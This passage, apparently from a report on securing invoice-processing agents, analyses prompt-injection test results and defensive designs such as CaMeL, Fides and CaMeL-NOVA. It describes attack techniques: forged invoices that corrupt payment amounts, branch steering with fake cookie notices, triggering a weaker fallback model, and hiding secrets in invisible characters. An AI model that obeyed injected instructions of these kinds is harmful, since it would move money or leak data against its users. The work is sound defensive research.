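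In the test with the stronger Shade attacker, about 64% of requests fell back to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded on close to nine in ten of those requests and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered directly. With the original attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests it handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

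The browser results were similar, though less extreme. About 16% of attempts involved a fallback, and these produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks, 20 of them against Opus 4.8. By these figures, attacks succeeded about one time in six when the session fell back to Opus 4.8, and less than one time in 100 when Fable 5.1 handled it alone. In the screen test, one of the two successful attacks came through the fallback, which received 10% of requests.

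For Fable 5.1, then, comparing coding with screen control largely means comparing two models. But the fallback doesn't explain everything. The stronger Shade attacker also hijacked Opus 5 itself. Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks in the original coding test, yet the stronger attacker hijacked it at a rate of 19.47%.

These results also don't show that Fable 5.1 is immune. The classifier removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so those that reached Fable 5.1 may have contained weaker attacks. The attacks may also have suited the older model better, because Gray Swan trained at least the original coding attacker against earlier Claude models, and the browser attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7, the version before Opus 4.8. On the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, where Gray Swan chose attacks that worked across many models, attacks succeeded about as often against the fallback (1 of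 1,653 runs) as against Fable 5.1 (4 of 5,471).

The model named in a buyer's contract may not be the one that reads a malicious invoice, because an older model takes over when a safeguard is triggered. Invoices seldom resemble hacking, so this should be rare in the invoice office. But an attacker who knows about the fallback could in principle add hacking-related text to an invoice to bring in the older model. Security tests therefore need to cover the whole product, including the fallback model.

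### What zero successes can show

Fable 5.1's result of no successes in 110 browser scenarios is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a rate of zero. Statisticians use the rule of three for such cases. If an event has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives the largest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, and for large n this is approximately:

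p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 110 scenarios, the limit is 3 ÷ 110, or about 2.7%. At the 95% confidence level, the result is therefore compatible with attackers succeeding in up to about 2.7% of scenarios of this kind, given ten attempts at each.

Ten attempts on the same scenario are not ten independent trials, so calculating the limit from all 1,100 attempts would make it too low, at 0.27%. The February results showed how strongly success can depend on the scenario. An eleventh attempt on a scenario that has already withstood ten adds little information about the next scenario.

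The earlier loss calculation assumed that one in 1,000 malicious invoices would hijack a supervised desktop agent. By the rule of three, the office would need about 3,000 independent tests to support that figure, even if none of the attacks succeeded. The tests would also have to resemble the attacks the office will face. Anthropic's 110 curated environments are in some respects harder than a random sample of web pages, because the attacks were of high quality and the model was certain to encounter them. But the rule of three does not account for real attackers, who look for whatever works and then repeat it.

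### Other developers' models

Gray Swan's benchmark is also the best source here for comparing developers. It grew out of public competitions in which people wrote injections against leading models. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes these competitions. The scenarios test for irreversible harm, including stealing private data, destroying data and making unintended payments.

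Attacks succeeded least often against Fable 5.1, at 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15, followed by Opus 5 at 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other developers' models, Anthropic reports that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, while most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Choosing a model carefully may therefore reduce an office's hijacking risk more than switching interfaces would.

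The comparison isn't perfectly even. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection and, as Anthropic understands it, tested other developers' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because some of the attacks were tailored to those models, which tend to do worse as a result. Gray Swan chose attacks that work on many models, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well each model would resist an attacker who focused on it alone.

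Cheaper models have improved too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and screen control. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. This is the second result to suggest that screen control is a particular weak point on that benchmark, although both results may come from the same collection of attacks.

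### Better models and better attackers

Some observers have concluded that prompt injection is nearly solved, at least for browsers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited a zero success rate for attacks across 129 browser scenarios. It also noted that the success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test had fallen from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes.

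But such numbers can go out of date quickly, as Opus 5's did. In the September card, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its benchmark, the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%. The new browser attacks succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios with safeguards off and in none with auto mode on.

A fixed security test replays a set list of attacks, while an adaptive test lets the attacker study the defence and change tactics until something works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published defences against injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that fixed tests can create a false sense of security.

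The two coding tests also show how much the measured rate depends on the attacker. Against the original Shade attacker, Opus 5 looked like one of the safer models, with an attempt-level rate of 2.68% compared with 9.26% for Fable 5.1. Against the stronger attacker, on the same 40 scenarios, its rate was 90.93%, making it the most vulnerable of the four models Anthropic tested. Even the original Shade was more demanding than a list of old attacks, because Gray Swan had trained it on the test scenarios.

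The September card has no screen-control results from a similarly strengthened attacker. The low rates of 0.07% for Fable 5.1 and 0.18% for Opus 5 may reflect real resistance, or they may reflect a weak attack, as with the 2.68% that Opus 5 scored in coding before Gray Swan improved Shade. Only a stronger attack on the screen scenarios could show which explanation is right.

Anthropic can reasonably reply that the stronger Shade attacker is far more dangerous than most real ones. It practised on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. A fraudster usually doesn't know which model an office uses, what instructions it has or which safeguards are running, and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. Someone who sends a single malicious invoice to many offices is almost certainly less likely to succeed now than in February. The argument is weaker for attackers who can practise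 on the same product before they send anything, as any customer of a public desktop agent can.

More capable models are also not reliably more resistant to injections. In the September tests, the less capable Sonnet 5 had lower attack success rates than Fable 5.1 in coding and in the browser, partly because of the fallback, but a higher rate through the screen. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic's November model as moderately more capable than the one before it, but that alone doesn't show how easily injections will work against it.

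Better models and safeguards appear to have made hijacking harder and more expensive, but nobody has shown it to be impossible. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The evidence does not show that a screen always makes a model easier to deceive, so the stronger argument for Design B is about what a hijacked agent can do.

The earlier loss calculation assumed that each successful attack on Design A would lose £50,000. At the 2.68% success rate measured for Opus 5 against the original coding attacker, the expected loss would be £1,340 per malicious invoice. At the 90.93% measured for the same model against the stronger attacker, it would be about £45,500. These rates come from coding tests, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show how much an estimate can change when the attacker improves and the agent stays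 the same. Design B would limit the loss from a single payment to £1,000 at either rate. Some narrow designs also prevent injected text from adding any action.

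## Narrow agents that an injected instruction cannot redirect

In several designs, an agent settles its sequence of actions before it opens a document such as an invoice, so nothing written in the document can add another action. This protection doesn't depend on how often a model follows hidden instructions, so it doesn't weaken when attackers get better at making models follow them.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues argued that general-purpose agents were unlikely to give reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. They thought better training and detection would help, but that attackers could still find ways around them. They argued that developers could secure an agent for one application by giving up its ability to carry out arbitrary tasks. The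 later coding attacks on Opus 5 suggest that their June 2025 forecast about general agents still holds.

The governing rule in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The rule also covers the agent's output, which could leak private data through a link or mislead another agent that reads it. Willison (2025), in a commentary with the same title, goes further and assumes that anyone who gets malicious text in front of a model controls everything it does next, including its tool calls.

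### Six design patterns

The simplest pattern is the action selector. The model translates a request into one or more actions from a fixed list, such as showing a customer their last order, and never sees the results. Injected text in a document or database can't affect the model, because the model reads neither. A malicious request can still make it pick the wrong action. The pattern can't be used for invoices, because the agent can't read data and respond to it.

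In plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside material, and the harness then carries out the list. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email. The agent also can't change its plan in response to what it finds.

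This pattern provides control-flow integrity, which means that outside content cannot add, remove or reorder the agent's actions. The remaining danger is a data-flow attack, which leaves the planned actions in place but corrupts the values they use. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that control-flow integrity still allows outside data to decide which branch of a plan runs, but not to create a new branch.

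Map-reduce uses a separate copy of the model to read each document. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. Each copy answers only yes or no to whether its file is an invoice, and a later step emails the files marked yes. An instruction in a malicious file can get that file sent, but it can't affect how other files are treated or make the agent search for confidential ones. The restriction also prevents the agent from using anything in a document that doesn't fit the permitted form of answer.

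*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a more general design with two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading their contents. Ordinary code fills in the values when the tool is called. An injection can therefore corrupt a value but can't instruct the model that holds the tools. However, because the privileged model never reads the text, it can't detect that a document is absurd or calls for a different approach.

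With code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a whole program that can include loops, conditions and calls to quarantined models. This allows more complicated tasks than a plain list of steps, but the program still can't handle a situation it has no code for. Values drawn from outside material can also be false.

The last pattern, context minimisation, deals with malicious text in the user's own request. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, and the harness then deletes the request before the model writes its reply. The instruction can't influence the reply directly, although it may already have influenced the query. The model also can't tailor its reply to details of the request that the query left out.

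### How CaMeL controls values as well as actions

In the dual-model design, an attacker can still change the data that a planned step uses. Google DeepMind built CaMeL, a system published in 2025, to fix this flaw. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder. The agent plans to get the email, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the reminder. An attacker who wrote that email can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Every step then runs as planned, but the reminder goes to the attacker.

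Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts of CaMeL work together to prevent this:

1. The planner, a privileged model, receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the data that the tools return.
2. The reader, a quarantined model without tools, extracts information from untrusted text in a form the program specifies, such as an email address.
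3. The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
4. The interpreter gives each value labels that record where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its labels, so an address taken from an untrusted email is also untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

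In Willison's example, a policy could let the program read the last email at any time but send email only to trusted recipients. If the extracted address is in the user's contacts, the system sends the reminder. If it isn't, the system can ask the user whether to send it. The interpreter acts as a reference monitor, checking each of these calls against the policy.

The labels showing who may read a value protect against a different attack. Suppose the quarantined model reads a confidential file and an attacker's email, and instructions in the email cause it to put the file's contents in a reply. A policy can block text derived from the file from being sent to anyone without permission to read it, even a known contact.

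### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments, along with a set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted it for teams of agents and attacked each of five models 949 times. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, even though the researchers had set no policies on values. The benefit depended heavily on the model. CaMeL reduced the rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without it. In every attack that succeeded despite CaMeL, one agent passed untrusted text to another as an instruction, which can't happen with a single agent.

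*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded on the original benchmark. But without an attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. CaMeL ran through an adapter, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

A result of zero is more informative here than in Anthropic's browser tests, because CaMeL's design rules out a whole class of attacks. The test mainly checks that the software works as intended.

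*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) separates the effect of the fixed plan from that of the policies. It pairs each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file that a plan for the user's task would never include, so the fixed plan should block the attack without any policy. In the other 47, the plan already contained everything the attacker needed.

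With the policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of harmless runs with one model and 71% with another, and attacks succeeded in five of 622 attacked runs. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in any completed run, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of harmless runs with either model. In this test, the policies stopped the last 0.8% of attacks but cut the number of completed harmless runs by almost half. The test may understate the value of the policies, because AgentDojo is older than CaMeL and its attacks were not aimed at CaMeL's weak points. An attacker who knew that the plan was fixed would concentrate on changing values, which only the policies protect.

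Two of the five successful attacks came from a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The attacker did not add a branch, so the plan technically kept its control-flow integrity. It still gave no protection, because a fixed plan protects an agent only if it leaves out most of what the agent could do.

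Most of the ordinary failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. In other cases, a tool couldn't find records for the requested period and returned those for a nearby one, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch. An invoice program could make the same mistake if its matching function returned last month's order from the right supplier.

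The loss in task completion is shrinking as models improve, because stronger models write better plans. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. CaMeL also takes more preparation than an ordinary agent. Developers have to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner must write code to process outputs it never receives.

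### Microsoft's Fides

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system developed at Microsoft. Its planner chooses one action at a time, like an ordinary agent, and can see trusted results. When a tool returns untrusted data, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

If the planner needs information from a variable, it can query a quarantined model that returns an answer of a restricted type. For example, a query about whether an email contains a meeting request can return only yes or no. This gives an attacker one bit of influence, which a policy may allow even though it would block free text. The planner can also read the whole variable, but Fides then treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions.

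The researchers tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Excluding cases that the benchmark had misjudged, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary planner, 21 times against Fides without policy checks, and never against Fides with them. Adding policy checks to the ordinary planner also stopped every attack. The policies therefore provided the security in this test, while hiding data in variables mainly let the agent do more work under those policies.

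| Share of harmless tasks completed | Ordinary planner, no policies | Ordinary planner with policies | Fides with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Fides did worse than the ordinary planner on travel tasks, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were deliberate refusals, because the task required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The tests did not include the restricted answers, so they provide no evidence of how much harm an attacker could do with one bit.

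Fides is more flexible than CaMeL because it can adjust its plan as it goes, but it must call the planner at every step. In a version for desktop tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens (the units of text a model processes) for CaMeL and 29.6 times for Fides.

Costa and colleagues also sorted the AgentDojo tasks by whether the agent has to read data before it can choose its actions. It did in only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, compared with about 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks. How easily an agent can be protected therefore depends partly on whether it can plan before reading data, not only on how narrow it is. CaMeL can accept a wide variety of requests as long as the planner can work out the steps in advance, while a much narrower agent is hard to protect if its one job is to do whatever incoming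 messages ask.

### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks its policies while the program is running, so it may detect a forbidden step only after completing several others. CaMeLoT, an extension from September 2026, checks the whole plan before running it. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the steps between them. It marks each tool call on the map, along with any arguments that come from untrusted sources. A program called a model checker then searches all the possible paths for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, CaMeLoT sends the planner a description of the path so that it can correct the plan.

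One of the rules that Nikolaou and colleagues give as an example concerns payments:

always: send_money is called ⇒ neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted

A value is "tainted" if it comes from an untrusted source or if CaMeLoT can't establish its source in advance. Other rules govern the order of events. For instance, an agent that responds to security alerts must confirm which computer is affected before it disconnects it. The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for such an agent. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that are hard to express in CaMeL, which checks each call separately.

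CaMeLoT fully reproduced 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies in the comparison. Most of the other six depended on facts available only when the program runs, such as who currently has access to a shared file. The two systems therefore have to work together.

The checks also block legitimate work. In a run of all 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacks, both systems blocked 17 plans, including six of the 16 for banking. CaMeLoT treats doubtful values as untrusted and ignores the conditions on branches and loops, so it sometimes rejects a plan because of a path that could never occur. The planner can usually try again easily, but this helps only if some plan for the task would pass the checks.

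### A forged invoice in Design B

If the model in Design B runs in an ordinary loop, an injected instruction could still make it skip the matching step or queue several payments in a row, each below the limit. Plan-then-execute removes that freedom. The office could use this program for every invoice:

```
invoice = read_invoice(file)
order = match_order(invoice)
if order.found:
    queue_payment(order.supplier, invoice.amount)
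```

A model reads the invoice and fills in the supplier, order number and amount, but it does not choose the next step. An instruction in a forged invoice to make a second payment has no effect, because the program has only one payment step. The invoice can still determine whether that step runs, which depends on whether the invoice matches a purchase order.

It can also corrupt the amount. Suppose the order was for £400 and the forged invoice is for £9,500. The plan runs as intended and passes the false amount to the payment function, where the £1,000 limit blocks the payment. If the forged invoice is for £950 instead, the payment goes through and the office overpays by £550. The money goes to the account on the supplier list, so the forger gains only if they are a dishonest supplier or have taken over the supplier's bank account.

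The limit applies to each payment, so twenty forged invoices for £950 each would cost the office £19,000 if they all matched the same order. To prevent this, the payment function also has to record which orders the office has paid and block a second payment for the same order.

CaMeLoT's example payment rule would block every payment here, because the amount and the order number that determines the supplier both come from the invoice and are therefore tainted. The office needs a more precise policy that accepts a supplier found on its list and an amount below the limit. Garby and colleagues call such an exception an endorsement, meaning a deliberate decision to trust a value despite its source.

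Endorsements let the Randori agent complete more legitimate tasks but exposed it to one kind of attack. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks. In both, the user had asked Randori to read a file and pay as instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsements, Randori blocked this attack. CaMeL's developers found a successful attack of the same kind and consider it outside the scope of their system. Labels that record where a value came from cannot distinguish a real invoice from a forged one, because both come from outside.

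The office can close this gap by taking the amount from its own purchase order, so that a false figure on the invoice does not affect the payment. But the program can then no longer handle partial deliveries, shipping charges or agreed price changes, so a clerk has to.

### Weaknesses in ten applications

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied their patterns to ten applications and compared several designs for each. The table lists the most protective design for each application and the main drawback they acknowledge.

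| Application | Most protective design | Remaining weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| File assistant | A separate model reads each file and gives a restricted answer | A malicious file may end up in the wrong place |
| Database analyst | Code processes the results in a sandbox, and no model reads them | Charts and analyses can leak data, and the agent can't judge whether its results answer the question |
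| Email and calendar | Fixed plan with a quarantined reader | Replies can hide confidential data or carry injections to colleagues |
| Customer service | List of permitted requests, with the customer's text removed before the reply | The agent refuses valid requests that the developers didn't foresee |
| Booking | Fixed plan with a quarantined reader | None stated |
| Product recommender | A separate model reduces each review to fixed categories | A fake review can claim every good quality |
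| CV screening | A separate model scores each CV | Candidates can inflate their own scores |
| Medicine leaflets | The agent shows only extracts from the leaflet | A user can make the search miss warnings |
| Medical diagnosis | Symptom summary without free text | Symptoms have to fit a rigid form |
| Software engineering | The agent sees outside code only as a strictly formatted description | The agent loses explanations and examples, and an injection might survive the formatting |

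Most of the remaining attacks target data rather than the sequence of actions. The researchers consider some of them tolerable because the attacker gains no more than they could by ordinary dishonesty. A candidate who hides an instruction in a CV can no longer lower anyone else's score. They can still raise their own, but they could also do that by lying about their experience. The booking assistant probably has a similar weakness, though the researchers list none, because a hotel could plant text in its description to get a better rating.

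That defence doesn't work for email. A quarantined model that drafts a reply may read both the attacker's message and the user's confidential correspondence. The researchers acknowledge that it could encode secrets in characters that don't appear on screen, so even a careful reviewer would miss them. CaMeL's labels could block that reply, but they would also block many legitimate replies based on private mail.

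Strict formatting can still let an injected instruction through. For the software engineering agent, the researchers suggest limiting the names of functions in outside code to about 30 characters. Willison doubts that this is safe and gives run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance() as an example of a name that might persuade a model to delete files. An invoice amount is much safer because a number can be false but can't contain an instruction.

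### Whether the protection is provable

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe their patterns as giving "provable resistance to prompt injection". The description is fair for control flow, because outside text can't change which actions a model chooses if the model never receives that text, however susceptible it is to injection. But this assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, the labels are right, the interpreter has no bugs, and the policies forbid what they should.

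Garby and colleagues found errors in CaMeL's interpreter. The interpreter updates a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so a program can reveal whether a bank balance is above some figure by leaving a variable unchanged. Inserting an untrusted value into text could also make the value count as trusted. CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is sound, and its developers have called for one. Garby and colleagues wrote a replacement in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that secret or untrusted data cannot influence protected results except by preventing the program from finishing or through an explicit endorsement.

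Their proof removes one source of error, but it can't show that the owner has chosen the right policy. Salesforce's list of approved sites, for example, worked as written and still let data out. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that people who are asked for approval too often may start agreeing to everything. Willison worries about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, because he finds them difficult himself.

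A narrow task helps most here. A general assistant needs policies for every tool it might use and every kind of data it might combine, and its planner writes a new program for each request. Design B has one function that moves money, and the office can write its program once and have an accountant review it. The model now only reads invoices and no longer decides what to do, so arguably little of the agent is left. For routine invoices this is a small loss, since the steps hardly vary.

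Even then, the guarantee covers only what happens after an invoice arrives. If a fraudster persuades a clerk to add a false supplier to the list, the program will pay that supplier's invoices as long as they match an order and stay below the limit.

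## Carrying those guarantees over to agents that use a screen

The program for Design B works because its author knows in advance what each of the three functions does and returns. Design A's desktop agent has no such functions to call. To pay an invoice, it has to find the email program, check whether a message is already open, and locate the bank's payment button. An ordinary computer-use agent learns these things by taking a screenshot before each action. But the screenshot may also contain an attacker's text, and isolation depends on keeping that text away from the planning model.

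Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* that agents that call typed tools largely avoid this conflict. A planner can work from a function's description without seeing any data. On a web page, however, the buttons the planner needs appear in the same picture as the comments and adverts it must not read.

### A complete plan before the first screenshot

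In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to resolve the conflict by having the planner predict what the screen might show. The planner writes a complete program before it starts, with a branch for each situation it expects. A quarantined vision model looks at the screen while the program runs and supplies descriptions and coordinates. The researchers call the system CaMeL-NOVA, and they instruct the planner to build its programs from three kinds of step:

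1. Observe: the vision model describes the screen, or the program collects the text of the page.
2. Verify: a quarantined model compares the description with a prediction, such as that a cookie notice is visible, and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The interpreter then takes the matching branch.
3. Act: the vision model returns the coordinates of a described element, and the program clicks or types there.

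The planner never receives these answers, so it has to write instructions for handling them without knowing what they will be. Some situations recur in almost every task, such as a closed browser or a click that has no effect, and the planner's own instructions include advice about them. On 60 tasks with up to three attempts each, CaMeL-NOVA completed 35, while a version without the advice and the verification step completed 11.

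### A plan for one task

One of the tasks in OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, was "Browse the natural products database." The request does not identify the database or describe what is on the screen. GPT-5 wrote a plan that works roughly as follows:

1. Get a description of the screen and test three predictions: that a website is open, that the browser shows an empty search page, and that only the desktop is visible.
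2. Check for a cookie notice. If there is one, try four descriptions of its "accept" button, looking for each in the screenshot and then in the page's list of elements.
3. If a website is open, search within it, and search the wider web if the results look irrelevant. If only the desktop is visible, open a browser first. If none of the predictions is right, try the address bar anyway.
4. Check for cookie notices again, then look for a link to one of three named databases or to any other natural products database.
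5. On the new page, deal with cookies a third time and look for a way to browse or search, scrolling down up to three times.
6. Check whether a database is now on the screen, and mark the task as done or failed.

In the test, the browser was already open at drugs.com, a website about medicines, and the database was a page on that site a few links away. The planner had no access to this information. The three databases in its plan were all elsewhere, so the plan relied on its more general descriptions to find the right link. The researchers still present it as a good plan. They contrast it with one by Gemini 3 Pro that had too few branches and was too quick to leave the site and search for databases from the model's prior knowledge.

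### The complexity gap

Foerster and colleagues compared plans for desktop tasks with CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, where the agent has typed tools.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's answer | 1.9 | 24.2 |

About half the steps in a desktop plan are fallbacks that don't run on any given occasion. They make the agent more reliable but less secure. The last row shows 24 branches, and at each one something on the screen can influence what the program does next. A planner that allows for more situations therefore gives an attacker more choices to try to affect.

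### What the 57% figure measures

The paper's headline result is that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. The figure comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 62 of 109 tasks under CaMeL-NOVA. It had five attempts at each task, and a task counted as completed if any succeeded. It completed 31 tasks (28%) on the first attempt.

The 109 tasks are those the unprotected Claude agent solved in a single attempt. The headline figure therefore compares five attempts by the protected agent with one by the unprotected agent. With one attempt each, the protected agent retained only 28%. That slightly understates its relative performance, because the unprotected agent probably solved some of the tasks by luck and might not solve them again. The set also leaves out any task that only the protected agent could solve.

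Counting the best of five attempts also assumes that someone can tell which one worked. The researchers acknowledge that this gives an upper bound and suggest that developers could build a way to choose among several plans. Running all five would be a bad idea in the invoice office, where a second attempt may result in a second payment.

The unprotected agent also performed below its best. It scored 37.7% when the researchers limited it to 15 steps per task to save time and money, compared with its published score of 58.1% with 50 steps. Nobody knows what share of that higher score the protected agent would keep.

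On the full benchmark, the researchers tested only UI-TARS, a small open-source vision model, with GPT-5 as the planner. OSWorld cannot automatically mark 30 of its 369 tasks and counts those as passes.

| Tasks completed | Unprotected, one attempt | Protected, one attempt | Protected, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 339 tasks that OSWorld can mark | 60 (17.7%) | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%) |
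| All 369, with 30 automatic passes | 90 (24.4%) | 81 (22.0%) | 107 (29.0%) |

The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small models, from 24.4% to 29.0%, but this again compares one attempt with three. With one attempt each, the protected agent did slightly worse than UI-TARS alone, even though a much stronger model planned for it.

The token overhead of 1.88 times is modest, but generated tokens, which cost more than the tokens models read, rose about 35-fold. On a sample of 17 tasks with up to five attempts each, CaMeL-NOVA used $5.40 of paid model time, while the version based on Fides, with its 29.6-fold overhead, used $76.07. On the set of 60 tasks, the Fides version completed only one more task in five attempts than the CaMeL version, 40 compared with 39.

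### Branch steering

A fixed plan stops an attacker from adding actions, but the attacker can still change the vision model's input and so influence which branch runs or where a planned click lands. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, most plans for web tasks include a step that dismisses cookie notices, so the agent may click an advert that looks like one and end up on the attacker's website, even though the program ran exactly as written.

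Branch steering, a kind of data-flow attack, can do more on a screen than with typed tools. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, observe that what a click means can change even when the program is fixed. The effect of a planned click on "the accept button" depends on what the vision model identifies as that button. Control-flow integrity therefore guarantees less on a desktop, because an attacker who can't add a click may still be able to change what an existing click does.

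How much harm this causes depends on the plan. Foerster and colleagues think an attacker needs only one successful deception to send the agent to the wrong site or make its task fail. To steal money, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a payment, an agent that is logged in, and at least two deceptions that fit together, such as one about the recipient field and one about the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads and sends something. These conditions would protect people who mostly use an agent for browsing. They would protect the invoice office much less, because its agent is logged in to the bank and all its plans include a payment.

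*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, presents a benchmark of such attacks, with tasks ranging from bank transfers to changes in medicine doses. Attacks succeeded in 67 of 74 cases against an ordinary agent and in 65 of 74 against CaMeL-NOVA, so the fixed plan gave almost no protection. Yet CaMeL-NOVA stopped all 51 of the prompt injections tried on OS-Harm, an existing benchmark. Separating the planner from the screen works very well against the attacks it was designed for, but attackers who know about it have an obvious alternative in branch steering.

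### Why clicks resist policy checks

CaMeL's policies stop data-flow attacks by checking the arguments of typed tools. A click's only arguments are its coordinates, which don't reveal what it will do. Foerster and colleagues therefore concluded that policies about meaning don't carry over to clicks, and left CaMeL's policies out of their system. They expect any defence of the values in a desktop plan to be probabilistic, because it depends on a model's judgement of what is on the screen.

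They tested two defences of this kind. One compares the vision model's answer with the underlying structure of the web page, and the other adds a second model that inspects the screenshot. The first caught six of ten attacks with fake cookie notices, and the second caught five of ten in a more advanced version. The defences also raised false alarms on four and three of 17 harmless tasks, respectively. Stricter checks would catch more attacks but block more legitimate work.

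The conclusion is right about a click considered alone, but other software may be able to determine what the click will do. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces each button to its event handler, the code an application runs when someone presses it. Developers can then write rules for that code as they would for a typed tool. The system blocked more than 99% of attacks across three benchmarks, one of which involved operating apps through the screen, and reduced task completion by about 9%. However, someone has to analyse every application in advance, partly with language models, and the applications have to be trustworthy.

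Zingrillo and colleagues instead check the web requests and typed tool calls that result from an agent's actions. Their system, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch of the plan before the agent looks at the screen. It blocked all 199 attacks in their benchmark, whereas 174 succeeded when the researchers turned off the protection that each attack was meant to test. This is strong evidence that the checks work, but it isn't a guarantee, because a model writes the limits. The researchers examined the limits for 30 cases and found two errors, one of which allowed an unauthorised operation.

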